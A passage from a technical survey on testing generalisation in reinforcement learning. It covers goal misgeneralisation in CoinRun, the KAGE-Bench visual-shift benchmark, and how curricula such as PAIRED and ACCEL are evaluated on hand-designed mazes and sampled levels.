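The agent may not have represented the coin as a separate object. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help improved performance, but when the method relied on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. Their analysis suggested that this internal state did not represent the coin.

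Langosco and colleagues also wanted a definition of goal misgeneralisation that did not depend on someone's impression of a video. They compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode:

$$P_{\text{goal}}(\tau) = \sum_R w(R)\,P(\tau \mid R), \qquad P_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d w(d)\,P(\tau \mid d).$$

The left-hand sum gives the probability of the trajectory if an agent pursuing a goal produced it, averaged over possible goals $R$. The right-hand sum gives its probability under a "device" $d$, a rule that turns observations into actions without any goal. The weights $w$ are prior probabilities. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its test reward is low and, on average, $P_{\text{goal}}$ exceeds $P_{\text{device}}$.

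They checked the definition in a small grid world. Paths that headed efficiently for the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.0674 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the evidence still comes from behavioural tests such as the permeable wall. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition also never specifies how low a "low" reward has to be.

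### Why 59% of the coins means little by itself

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* on the same number of levels for the same number of steps, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. Taken alone, this result looks as though the agent had partly learned to look for coins.

The baseline policy switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right while pressing down. It was untrained and did not use the screen, and it collected 55.50% of the coins.

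If both policies played 50,000 levels, the sampling error on the difference is only about 0.3 percentage points, so the trained agent's lead of 3.63 points is unlikely to be due to chance in which levels were sampled. But the lead isn't evidence that the agent was looking for coins, because an agent that avoids monsters and lava gets further through a level and so passes more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this could account for the whole difference. In one level they watched, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

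The baseline is an imperfect comparison because it ignores the coin and also plays badly. A better baseline is the trained agent itself with the coin made invisible. When Shah and colleagues tried this, their original agent earned nearly the same reward as before, which suggests it had been hitting coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as a baseline. Their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline implied, so they may have been weakly attracted to it.

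Armstrong and colleagues mainly presented a remedy, a proprietary algorithm called ACE. It collected images from 50 moved-coin levels, without rewards, and produced two candidate goals. A person picked the right one, and the agent trained for another 100,000 steps on moved-coin levels, using its own estimate of the reward. The retrained agent collected 71.70% of the coins. A cautious version, which pursued the average of the two goals with no human choice, collected 65.42%. Over the baseline, the standard agent gained 3.6 points, the cautious version 9.9 and the full version 16.2.

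ACE trained on the new kind of level, so these results are not zero-shot, but they do help classify the original failure. Shah and colleagues reserve the term goal misgeneralisation for agents that could achieve the intended goal in the new setting after a little tuning. The extra training was one two-thousandth of the original 200 million steps, so the agent probably already had the skills needed to reach a moved coin.

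### Policies that agree on every level

Suppose two policies are equally good at surviving obstacles, but one seeks the coin and the other runs right.

| | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin moved |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks the coin** | Collects it | Collects it |
| **Runs right** | Collects it | Collects it only if it is in the way |

An ordinary CoinRun test suite contains only levels from the left-hand column. If two policies earn the same expected return in every scenario of a suite, their expected averages over the suite are equal. Increasing the number of levels from 1,000 to a million would make each average more precise but would not reveal a difference between the policies.

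A few levels from the right-hand column make a difference, but an overall average can hide it. If the policy that runs right misses 40% of moved coins, and 2% of the suite's levels have a moved coin, those misses lower its overall average by only 0.8 percentage points. Training can settle on the wrong goal for the same reason. An evaluator who suspects a particular regularity should therefore report results separately for the levels that break it.

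The regularity can mislead both the agent and the evaluator even when it is imperfect. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a 99.6% correlation between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong. The researchers' trained agent easily beat this opponent. They made importance maps, which show the parts of the screen that affect the agent's choices. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which suggested that the agent was aiming the ball past its opponent. The researchers saw how much it depended on seeing the other paddle only when they hid the opponent and the agent could not return the ball.

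Tests like this are most convincing when the change doesn't make the task harder, so most of the more than 224 Atari variations that Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues draw on are simplifications. Moving the coin shouldn't make the task harder either, since a coin in the middle of a level is usually closer to the start than one at the end.

### "The training data left the goal open"

One reply is that the agents did nothing wrong, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned identical rewards in training and no one told the agents which was intended. Shah and colleagues agree that the feedback was correct but compatible with more than one goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term *goal-environment ambiguity* for cases where two goals produce indistinguishable behaviour in training but not elsewhere.

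The reply is strongest when even a person couldn't tell which behaviour is right. In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. The agents went for the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape. This is a mistake only if the designer cared about shape, and nothing in the training mazes showed whether the designer did.

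Given the ambiguity, the result doesn't show a fault in the learning algorithm, which found a policy that earned the available reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), researchers used a language model's feedback to correct agents that had learned to head for the corner of a maze. The correction failed when the goal had appeared only in or very near that corner during training. They concluded that the agent would keep confusing the goal with its position unless the training data or the network's architecture changed.

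A 98% success rate on the ordinary test levels supports the claim that an agent "learned to collect coins" no better than it supports "learned to run right", because the coin in those levels is always at the right-hand end. An evaluator has no excuse for reporting only the first explanation, whoever is to blame for the ambiguity, because someone who plans to use the agent where coins lie elsewhere needs to know which is true.

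Ambiguity doesn't explain every case, either. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' grid worlds, agents could keep the wrong goal even when some training levels contradicted it. Shah and colleagues give another example, a grid world where apples earn reward, monsters attack, and shields give protection but no reward. They trained agents on 25-step episodes, when monsters are nearly always around, and tested them on 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, the agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The training rewards had distinguished apples from shields, but favouring shields too much had reduced the agents' reward only slightly over 25 steps. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step episodes.

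Training data can be consistent with several goals, so the one an agent adopts also depends on its network and training method. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the adopted goal as something to predict, with experiments covering more than 100 training pipelines and over 250 unfamiliar test environments for each. The older demonstrations are weak evidence of how common the problem is, because researchers built many of them to produce it. Shah and colleagues proposed a more systematic study that would vary, at test time, the features that stayed fixed during training and count how many lead the agent to pursue the wrong goal.

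## KAGE-Bench: changing one visual property at a time

Moving the coin was informative because Langosco and colleagues changed nothing else in the game. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to the look of a platform game. It keeps the physics, reward and task fixed and changes one visual property, such as the background colour, between training and test. Researchers can therefore control individual properties directly, which Kirk and colleagues found they could not do with seed-based benchmarks.

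In the game, a character runs to the right over uneven ground for 500 time steps. The agent receives a single image of 128 by 128 pixels and can press left, right and jump in any combination. It earns reward for covering new ground and loses reward for each time step, jump and step without progress. A near-perfect run covers about 500 units, and an episode counts as a success if the character covers at least 490.

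### Why a lower score must come from the picture

Let $s$ be the state of the game, $o$ the image on the screen and $\xi$ the visual configuration, which is the context in this benchmark. The renderer $O_\xi(\cdot \mid s)$ gives the probability of each image in a given state. The policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ depends only on the image. Averaging over the possible images gives what Cherepanov and colleagues call the *induced state policy*:

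$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \int \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(do \mid s).$$

This is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ when the game has the look $\xi$. Suppose that, at a given ledge, a policy jumps with probability 0.9 when the background is black and 0.1 when it is purple. Changing the background from black to purple then has the same effect as keeping it black and switching to a policy that seldom jumps.

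Cherepanov and colleagues prove this in general. Write $M_\xi$ for the game with look $\xi$, $M$ for the underlying game without any picture, and $J$ for the expected return. For any two looks $\xi$ and $\xi'$,

$$J(\pi; M_\xi) - J(\pi; M_{\xi'}) = J(\pi_\xi; M) - J(\pi_{\xi'}; M).$$

The same game $M$ appears in both terms on the right, so only the agent's choice of actions can differ. A low score here therefore can't be due to a harder game, whereas a low score on new Procgen levels could be due to those levels being harder.

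The proof assumes a policy without memory and an image drawn afresh at each step. In some test conditions, the game picks a background once per episode. The argument then applies to each background separately, and the conclusion still holds after averaging over them. For an agent with memory, the definition would have to cover the whole history of images, but the game's appearance could still affect the score only through the agent's actions.

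### Six suites, 34 pairs and one kind of agent

The benchmark consists of 34 pairs of a training look and a test look, grouped into six suites:

- Agent appearance (5 pairs) changes the character, for example from a skeleton to a clown.
- Background (10 pairs) changes the colour or picture behind the scene.
- Distractors (6 pairs) adds figures or moving shapes that have no effect on the game.
- Effects (3 pairs) adds coloured point lights.
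- Filters (9 pairs) alters the whole image, for example its brightness, hue or sharpness.
- Layout (1 pair) changes the colour of the platforms from cyan to red.

Each pair is supposed to change only one property, but the pair that turns a teal circle into a pink line changes both shape and colour.

The baseline agent uses PPO and a small convolutional network, and sees one frame at a time. Cherepanov and colleagues trained it ten times for each pair, with 25 million steps per run, for a total of 340 runs and about 500 GPU hours. They tested the current policy on both looks about five times during each run, with 128 episodes per look.

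They then kept the highest value of each measure from each run, separately for the two looks, because they wanted to know whether a method could close the gap at any point in training. Someone who has to choose a policy without seeing the test scores would usually do worse. The two maxima can also come from different moments in training. The reported gap then compares two policies, but the theorem concerns only one. Given such generous scoring, a collapse is convincing but a gap of a few points is not.

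### Results by property

The table gives average success rates. The last two columns give the drop as a percentage of the training score.

| Suite | Success, training look | Success, test look | Drop in success | Drop in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 0.83 | 0.11 | 87% | 12% |
| Effects | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80% | 21% |
| Layout | 0.86 | 0.32 | 63% | 4% |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53% | 30% |
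| Distractors | 0.81 | 0.56 | 31% | 4% |
| Agent appearance | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21% | 2% |

Changes to lighting and colour across the whole image reduced success the most. Four coloured lights cut it from 0.89 to 0.04, and rotating every hue by 180 degrees cut it from 0.86 to 0.01. Changing the character reduced success by 8% to 31% of its original value.

Almost none of the ten background pairs is close to the average of 0.42. In five of them, the agent trained against plain black, and its success fell from about 0.91 to 0.03 on other backgrounds. In the other five, it trained against one picture, three pictures or three colours, and its success fell only from 0.89 to 0.83. Agents trained against a single picture scored 0.94 on it and still scored 0.85 on a different one. The severe failures therefore depend at least as much on training against plain black as on the new background.

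The effects of distractors also varied. Adding figures drawn from 27 different characters left success at 0.80. Adding seven shapes identical to the agent's character cut it from 0.75 to 0.06, presumably because the agent could no longer tell which one it was controlling.

The table is not a reliable ranking of how much each kind of property matters. Cherepanov and colleagues chose the pairs after a pilot study with the same kind of agent, deliberately mixing severe and mild cases, and the layout row uses only one pair. The changes also differ in size. A filter alters every pixel, often at the extreme end of its range, while the character occupies about 2% of the image.

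The number of altered pixels doesn't fully explain the drops in success, though. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026), in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*, used a similar design in simulated houses where an agent has to find an object such as a bed. They kept the floor plan, object positions and starting points the same and changed one aspect of the houses' appearance. Replacing the target with a different model of the same object barely altered the overall distribution of colours, but PPO's success fell from 0.94 to 0.58. New lighting altered the colours about five times as much but had no effect on PPO's success.

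The ranking also depends on the agent. On eight of the hardest KAGE-Bench pairs, Cherepanov and colleagues tried PPO with random coloured patches over its training images. It mastered all eight training looks and beat the plain agent on seven of the eight test looks. On the eighth, which had red platforms, its success rate was 0.04, compared with 0.32 for the plain agent. Four other methods, most of them designed for robustness to visual change, never learned to play. Cherepanov and colleagues attribute this to the way these methods crop or shift the training images, since the agent needs exact screen positions to time its jumps.

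### Moving forward and still failing

In several suites the agent covered nearly its usual distance but hardly ever succeeded. When the image lost all its colour, the average distance fell from 499 to 436 units, and success fell from 1.00 to 0.02.

Part of the explanation is that the success criterion is strict. The character moves about one unit per time step, so an agent that loses more than about ten of its 500 steps fails. Agents facing a grey screen still ran and jumped, but not cleanly enough to stay on schedule, so success fell by 98% while distance fell by only 13%. Someone who saw only the success figure might imagine an agent that stands still. Agents trained on black backgrounds came closer to that when tested on purple or noisy ones, where distance fell by more than half.

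Return is a poor substitute for either measure. Compare two of the pairs:

| Change | Loss of return | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One background picture to another | 170 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Cyan platforms to red | 161 | 0.86 | 0.32 |

The new picture reduced return slightly more than the red platforms did, but the red platforms reduced success far more. The two measures can rank the changes differently because return also penalises wasted effort. Under the default settings, each jump subtracts 10 points, while forward progress over a whole run adds about 100, so 17 unnecessary jumps would subtract 170 points without necessarily slowing the character down.

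Success rate can also mislead. A policy that ignores the screen and always presses right and jump succeeds in 59% of episodes, more than the trained agents manage on most of the test looks. Its return is about −5,000 because it is penalised for jumping at every step. A random policy never succeeds but has a higher return, about −3,900. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore report return, success and distance together.

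### Earlier versions built on the DeepMind Control Suite

Researchers had been changing the look of a fixed task for several years before KAGE-Bench, mostly with the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated movement tasks such as swinging up a pole on a cart or making a two-legged figure walk. The original suite never varies the camera, lighting or background, so nearly everything that changes on the screen is relevant to the task.

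*Measuring Visual Generalization in Continuous Control from Pixels* (2020) widened the suite's range of graphics and found that recent methods for learning from images did not perform well across it. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, Hansen and Wang (2020) trained agents in environments with a fixed appearance and tested them with random colours or video backgrounds. They also randomised the camera, lighting and textures when testing on a simulated robot arm.

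The closest forerunner is *The Distracting Control Suite* by Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021), which has separate settings from 0 to 1 for camera position, object colours and background. In one experiment, they trained agents without distractions and then increased one setting at a time. The best methods lost half their score at 0.2 for camera position, at 0.6 for colour, and before a video made up a tenth of the blended background. As in KAGE-Bench, the units are arbitrary, so these figures don't show that camera position matters three times as much as colour.

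KAGE-Bench can vary many more properties and runs much faster. Its simulator can reach 33 million steps per second on one graphics processor, although the baseline agent trains at about 52,000 steps per second.

### Changes in combination, and changes nobody listed

Testing one property at a time makes failures easy to attribute, but a robot moved to a new building will meet new walls, lighting and objects together. The separate effects don't reliably add up or multiply, so the single tests aren't enough to predict the combined result.

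Stone and colleagues found that combinations did more harm than multiplication would predict. One of their agents kept 80% of its normal score with a moving camera, 97% with changing colours and 87% with video backgrounds. Independent effects would have left it with 68%, but with all three at once it kept 42%. (These agents had trained with the distractions, so the result is not zero-shot.)

In Srivastava and colleagues' houses, adding up the losses from separate changes overestimated the combined loss for PPO and underestimated it for TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with a learned world model. PPO's losses from five separate changes added up to 0.94, its entire success rate, but its success rate fell by only 0.64 when all five were made together. Part of this gap arises because an episode that would fail from either the wallpaper or the sky alone counts as only one failure when both change.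 TD-MPC2's separate losses added up to 0.34, and its combined loss was 0.45.

Robot policies can do much worse. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) reports that some combinations of changes cut success to between 9.2% and 12.9%, even though the models performed reasonably well under each change alone.

An accurate prediction of the average can still be wrong about individual cases. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, tested robot policies that follow written instructions on 400 cases. They ran each case with each of six changes separately, including camera angle, lighting and wording, and then with all six together. For a policy called OpenVLA-OFT, at the middle level of severity, 13.5% of cases succeeded under each change alone but failed under the combination, while 13.75% failed under at least one change alone but succeeded under the combination. Because these two groups were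 almost equal in size, the success rate under the combination was within 0.25 percentage points of the share of cases that passed all six separate tests. But for individual cases, predictions based on the separate tests were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Evaluators can combine changes in KAGE-Bench's software, but they can't test every combination. Its 93 adjustable parameters form 4,278 pairs, even before choosing values for them. A sensible compromise is to add one test that combines all the expected changes, as Sawada and Kasahara did, and to use the single-change tests to investigate if agents do poorly on it. The combined test alone would not identify which changes had interacted.

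Combining properties doesn't help to test one that the designers left out. None of the 34 pairs moves the camera, for example, although Stone and colleagues had found that agents' scores fell as the camera moved further from its usual position. Cherepanov and colleagues list changes of geometry and perspective as future work. The direction of travel is also the same in every pair, so an agent that has learned only to keep moving right is not penalised, as in the original CoinRun.

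## Hand-designed mazes: judging curricula on a few levels

In the tests so far, researchers chose the training levels themselves or drew them at random. *Unsupervised environment design* leaves this choice to a program, which picks or builds levels to prepare the agent for new ones. The resulting sequence of levels is a *curriculum*. Researchers usually compare curricula by running the trained agents on a handful of mazes, most of them designed by hand.

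In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) describe the problem of having a program fill in the properties of an environment that a developer leaves open, such as the positions of the walls. *Domain randomisation* sets these properties at random, so it seldom produces rooms or corridors. Another method builds levels that make the agent's return as low as possible, but it can do this by walling off the goal, which teaches the agent nothing.

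Their own method, PAIRED, builds levels on which the agent has high *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. The best possible return is usually unknown, so PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, on the same levels and uses its return instead. For a level $\theta$,

$$\text{Regret}^{\theta}(\pi^P, \pi^A) = U^{\theta}(\pi^A) - U^{\theta}(\pi^P),$$

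where $U^{\theta}$ is the return on that level, $\pi^A$ is the antagonist's policy and $\pi^P$ is the policy of the agent under training. The level builder is itself a learning agent, with this regret as its reward. It gains nothing from an impossible maze, because both agents then earn zero. Agents earn more for reaching the goal quickly, so the builder gains most from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the other agent can't. As that agent improves, the builder has to find harder mazes.

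Regret also ranks policies differently from average return. Suppose the maximum return on each of five levels is 100, and a return of at least 75 counts as success. One policy earns 75 on every level. Another earns 100 on four levels and 0 on the fifth, so it has the higher average, 80 against 75. But its largest regret is 100, while the first policy's is 25. Minimising the largest regret therefore selects the first policy, which succeeds on every level. Dennis and colleagues proved that PAIRED finds a policy that minimises the largest regret if its three learners reach an equilibrium, though they are not guaranteed to reach one.

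### The same tiles in a new structure

PAIRED's mazes are grids of 15 by 15 tiles. The outer tiles are always wall, which leaves 169 for the builder to fill. The agent sees only a patch of 5 by 5 tiles and moves by turning or stepping forward. The test mazes have the same tiles, view, actions and goal, but different wall layouts.

Dennis and colleagues used six test mazes. Two had wall counts outside the training range. A third, Four Rooms, tested interpolation in wall count, but random placement would hardly ever produce its structure. A human designed the other three, Sixteen Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, to have long and difficult routes.

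Each method had five training runs, and each resulting agent had ten attempts at each maze. PAIRED's agents solved Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and Maze in 18%. Agents trained with the return-minimising builder solved Labyrinth in 10% of attempts and never solved Maze, and agents trained on random levels solved neither. Each method had 50 attempts per maze, so 10% is five successes, which could all have come from one training run.

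A shared test set matters more here than in Procgen, because each curriculum trains its agent on different levels. Training returns will tend to be lower under a curriculum that picks harder levels, so the generalisation gap would mostly reflect the choice of training levels.

Later researchers kept the mazes and added to them. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) tested on twelve mazes, including second versions of Labyrinth and Maze and two sets of corridors. *minimax* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the established maze benchmark in a faster software library. *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design* (Teoh, Li and Varakantham, 2025) still relied on eight human-designed mazes and five training runs per method.

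Teoh and colleagues also tested agents in a maze of 51 by 51 tiles, more than eleven times the area of the training levels, with a limit of 5,000 steps. Their method modifies existing curricula to favour levels where the agent meets unfamiliar situations. With one curriculum, this raised success in the large maze from under 10% to nearly 50%. With another, it made little difference there, though it had improved results on all eight smaller mazes. An agent that sees only a small patch of the maze gets much the same views in a large maze as in a small one, so the large maze probably tests its memory and persistence more than its response to new surroundings.

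Later papers also used some of the test mazes to choose training settings. Dennis and colleagues had chosen theirs on separate validation levels, including a different maze and labyrinth. Mediratta and colleagues chose theirs on Sixteen Rooms, Labyrinth and Maze, then included those three in their final twelve-maze results. Jiang and colleagues used the same three to choose settings, following earlier work. No agent trained on these mazes, so the scores are still zero-shot, but the designers had adjusted their methods to a quarter of the twelve-maze suite. This is the environment overfitting that Whiteson and colleagues had warned about.

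### One maze and five training runs

The Labyrinth results show that a single maze can be weak evidence for ranking methods. Mediratta and colleagues compared ACCEL, which makes small random edits to levels with high estimated regret, with a version of PAIRED that used a similar editor in place of its learned builder. Over five training runs, with 100 episodes each, ACCEL's solve rate on Labyrinth was 0.73 ± 0.18 and the modified PAIRED's was 0.51 ± 0.28. The ± values are standard errors, which estimate how much each average would vary if someone repeated all five runs. The difference between the methods, 0.22, is smaller than the modified PAIRED's standard error of 0.28.

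That standard error is also too large to be right. For five scores between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.51, it can't exceed 0.25. A value of 0.28 would be possible with four runs, so one run may be missing.

Playing more episodes would not help much, because a trained policy tends to solve a fixed maze nearly every time or hardly ever. ACCEL's score of 0.79 ± 0.20 on Maze is in effect a count of how many of its five policies could solve it, since four runs that always succeeded and one that always failed would give 0.80 ± 0.20.

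Three of the twelve tests (Four Rooms, Simple Crossing and Perfect Maze) use a new layout for each episode. ACCEL's standard errors were 0.02 to 0.05 on these three and 0.16 to 0.20 on the other nine. A policy that fails on one layout may succeed on the next, so averages vary less between training runs.

Mediratta and colleagues also reported a second set of results for ACCEL, this time from ten training runs:

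| Maze | ACCEL, five runs | ACCEL, ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Large Corridor | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Maze 2 | 0.33 | 0.85 |
| Maze 3 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Average of all twelve | 0.61 | 0.75 |

They did not explain the differences. The ten runs can't be the original five plus five more, since the extra five would have needed an average success rate of 1.37 on Maze 2. Chance may account for much of the change, but different settings or code could also have contributed.

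The choice of ACCEL baseline affects how large the paper's improvement looks. In the ten-run comparison, the best combination of changes to PAIRED averaged 0.79, slightly above ACCEL's 0.75. Compared with ACCEL's earlier average of 0.61, it would have looked like a large advance.

Scores can also differ because of how researchers collect test episodes. Mediratta and colleagues ran them one after another, whereas the original ACCEL evaluation ran several at once. They point out that the parallel method includes too many short episodes. In a maze, an episode ends early if the agent reaches the goal and otherwise lasts until time runs out, so including too many short episodes raises the success rate.

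Researchers used so few training runs mainly because each one took so long. In the older reference software, one run took 63 hours with random levels and 426 hours with PAIRED. Jiang and colleagues cut these times to about three and seven hours, which made ten runs practical and allowed other researchers to recheck the baselines.

### Random levels as a strong baseline

Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024), in *JaxUED*, rewrote the main methods in another fast library and found that training on random levels worked almost as well as the curricula. The table gives average success rates on the benchmark mazes over ten training runs. Here the ± is the standard deviation between runs, which is about three times the standard error. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates random levels and returns more often to those with high estimated regret. Its robust version trains only on the levels it returns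 to.

| Method | Older reference software | JaxUED |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.62 ± 0.05 | 0.69 ± 0.05 |
| PAIRED | 0.52 ± 0.13 | 0.61 ± 0.16 |
| PLR | not reported | 0.72 ± 0.08 |
| Robust PLR | 0.71 ± 0.04 | 0.66 ± 0.09 |
| ACCEL | 0.75 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.05 |

In the older software, ACCEL scored 0.13 higher than training on random levels. In JaxUED the lead was 0.03, although ACCEL had more steps of experience in that comparison. When Coward and colleagues limited the training mazes to 25 walls, training on random levels scored 0.54, compared with 0.47 for PLR, 0.46 for robust PLR and 0.17 for PAIRED.

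Part of the improvement may come from how JaxUED handles episodes. Earlier implementations of random training moved to a fresh batch of levels after a fixed number of steps, cutting off unfinished episodes. JaxUED lets each episode finish before drawing a new level, as ordinary reinforcement learning does. The older baseline may therefore have been weak because of its implementation, though Coward and colleagues did not test this change in isolation.

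It is also hard to compare methods on equal amounts of experience. PAIRED trains two agents, and earlier comparisons counted only one agent's steps. ACCEL uses extra steps to evaluate its edited levels. Mediratta and colleagues, for instance, gave their PAIRED variants 250 million steps and ACCEL 400 million. Coward and colleagues also ran a comparison that gave every method about 246 million steps, counting both of PAIRED's agents, and training on random levels remained competitive.

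The finding is somewhat uncertain because the published results for *minimax* differ. Coward and colleagues quote its success rates as 0.70 for robust PLR and 0.73 for ACCEL, but the *minimax* paper reports 0.82 and 0.83. If the higher figures are right, a well-implemented curriculum still beats JaxUED's random levels by at least 0.13. The two libraries also use different settings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the curriculum.

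*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) offers a reason why curricula might add so little. Calculating true regret takes too much computation in most environments, so PLR and ACCEL estimate it from the agent's own predictions of reward. In a simulated robot-navigation task, these estimates were poor at identifying levels that the agent could solve only some of the time, and one of the two common estimates did not correlate with this property at all. The agent's average success rate on levels in ACCEL's store was 94% to 97%, depending on the estimate, so it spent most of its practice on levels it had already mastered.

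Their alternative, Sampling For Learnability, runs the current policy on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate on a level. This value is zero for levels the agent always or never solves, and greatest for those it solves half the time. One interpretation is that $p$ is the chance of a useful success and $1-p$ is the room for improvement.

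### The worst of 10,000 levels

Rutherford and colleagues objected to judging curricula on hand-designed levels for two reasons. The levels are arbitrary, so an average over them does not represent performance in general. The levels also don't test a central claim of the field, that a curriculum protects the agent against the worst solvable levels. The theory behind PAIRED concerns the largest regret over all levels, which is hard to estimate from an average over a dozen mazes.

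They proposed measuring the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, of success: the average success rate on the worst-performing fraction of sampled levels. The procedure for each trained policy is as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 random levels in which the goal is reachable.
2. Run the policy for ten episodes on each level.
3. Select the $\alpha$ per cent of levels with the lowest success rates.
4. Run the policy again on those levels and average the new success rates.

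If $W_\alpha$ is the set of selected levels and $\hat p_\theta$ is the success rate on level $\theta$ in the new episodes, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{|W_\alpha|} \sum_{\theta \in W_\alpha} \hat p_\theta.$$

The second round of episodes is necessary because some levels enter the worst group only through bad luck. Without the check that the goal is reachable, the worst group would fill up with impossible levels on which every policy scores zero. Rutherford and colleagues calculate the value for each training run and then average over runs.

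At $\alpha = 100$, CVaR is the ordinary average success rate. At smaller values, it can distinguish policies with the same average. Suppose one policy always solves 99% of the levels and never solves the rest, while another solves each level 99% of the time. Both have an average success rate of 0.99. At $\alpha = 1$, which selects 100 of the 10,000 levels, the first policy has a CVaR of 0 and the second has 0.99.

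In their grid-maze experiments, most methods performed about equally on the hand-designed set, but Sampling For Learnability clearly beat the others on the worst sampled levels. In the robot-navigation task, all methods had similar averages over the full sample but differed on the worst levels. Because the same researchers proposed both the measure and the winning method, a comparison by others would be more convincing.

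Each policy has its own worst levels, so two CVaR scores usually come from different sets of levels. A method could have a better score and still fail on levels that the other method solves. Rutherford and colleagues therefore also compared methods in pairs on all 10,000 levels, counting the levels at each combination of success rates. Most levels were easy for both methods, and where the two differed, Sampling For Learnability more often had the higher rate.

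The score also depends on the generator. When Rutherford and colleagues halved the maximum number of walls in the grid mazes from 60 to 30, the methods performed very similarly even on their worst levels. The "worst case" is the worst part of a particular random sample, which may contain no difficult levels. The measure also needs a clear criterion for success and a generator that can produce solvable levels often enough, and some environments have neither.

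### Tasks that a generator seldom produces

Sampling 10,000 levels makes the test less arbitrary only if the generator's distribution is a sensible target. Placing walls independently at random is easy to program, but it produces scattered obstacles rather than the rooms, doors and corridors of a building, and few people need an agent for such levels. Rutherford and colleagues acknowledge that hand-designed levels show performance on tasks relevant to people, and they kept such levels alongside the new measure.

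A larger sample would not solve this problem. There are about $10^{43}$ ways to place 50 walls on 169 tiles, so 10,000 random levels have practically no chance of including any given maze. Layouts with long corridors are also rare as a group. An agent could have a high CVaR and still fail to solve Labyrinth, because the sample contained nothing like it.

Hand-designed levels can also test a particular skill. In a field of scattered walls, an agent can often reach the goal by heading roughly towards it and stepping around obstacles. In a labyrinth, it may have to move away from the goal for a long time and remember which passages it has tried. Testing whether an agent can do this takes a level that requires it, even if the generator rarely produces such levels.

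The case is stronger when the test levels come from outside the experiment. In a car-racing game that researchers also use to compare curricula, the generator draws each training track as a smooth loop through 12 points. The test uses 20 tracks modelled on real Formula One circuits, whose shapes nobody chose to suit a learning algorithm. Teoh and colleagues note that these tracks are too complex for 12 points to describe.

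The racing results were also much more stable than the maze results. Over ten training runs, Mediratta and colleagues' improved PAIRED had an average return of 641 ± 7, compared with 531 ± 7 for robust PLR, and it scored higher on average on 19 of the 20 tracks. An agent earns reward for each new stretch of road, so an incomplete lap still provides information, unlike a failed attempt at a maze. Three of the tracks had also been used for tuning, but improved PAIRED scored higher on at least 16 of the other 17.

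Designers can also make a hand-built suite larger. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) is a two-dimensional physics simulator in which an agent controls motors and thrusters to make a green shape touch a blue one while avoiding red ones. Agents train on randomly generated levels and are tested on 74 hand-designed ones, with tasks that resemble walking, grasping and simple video games. Each test level contributes 1.4 percentage points to the average, compared with 8.3 in a suite of twelve mazes and 12.5 in a suite of eight.

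A single odd level therefore matters far less in *Kinetix*, and the range of tasks makes it harder for one trick to succeed throughout. The tasks still reflect what the designers thought of, and the average cannot naturally be read as a success rate for some wider population of tasks. Adding levels also does not replace adding training runs. If one policy in five fails to learn a skill that many levels require, it will fail on all of those levels for the same reason.

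## Quadruped terrain: random levels and structured levels give different winners

With walking robots, researchers can compare curricula on random and designed levels in the same units, because heights, widths and angles describe the ground in both. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, applied fourteen curricula to five simulated four-legged robots: Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour, Boston Dynamics' Spot, and W01-TEK, built at Wrocław University of Science and Technology. They ran each curriculum five times on each robot, which produced 350 policies.

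On a given robot, the curricula differ in how they choose levels, while the learning algorithm (PPO), its settings, the network and the reward stay the same. Every curriculum gets the same number of time steps, 300 million on W01-TEK and a billion on the other robots. In practice the budgets are not quite equal, because methods that replay stored levels use a fifth to a quarter of their steps to score levels without learning from them. PAIRED also has a second agent that takes as many steps as the first, and the second agent's steps don't count towards the total.

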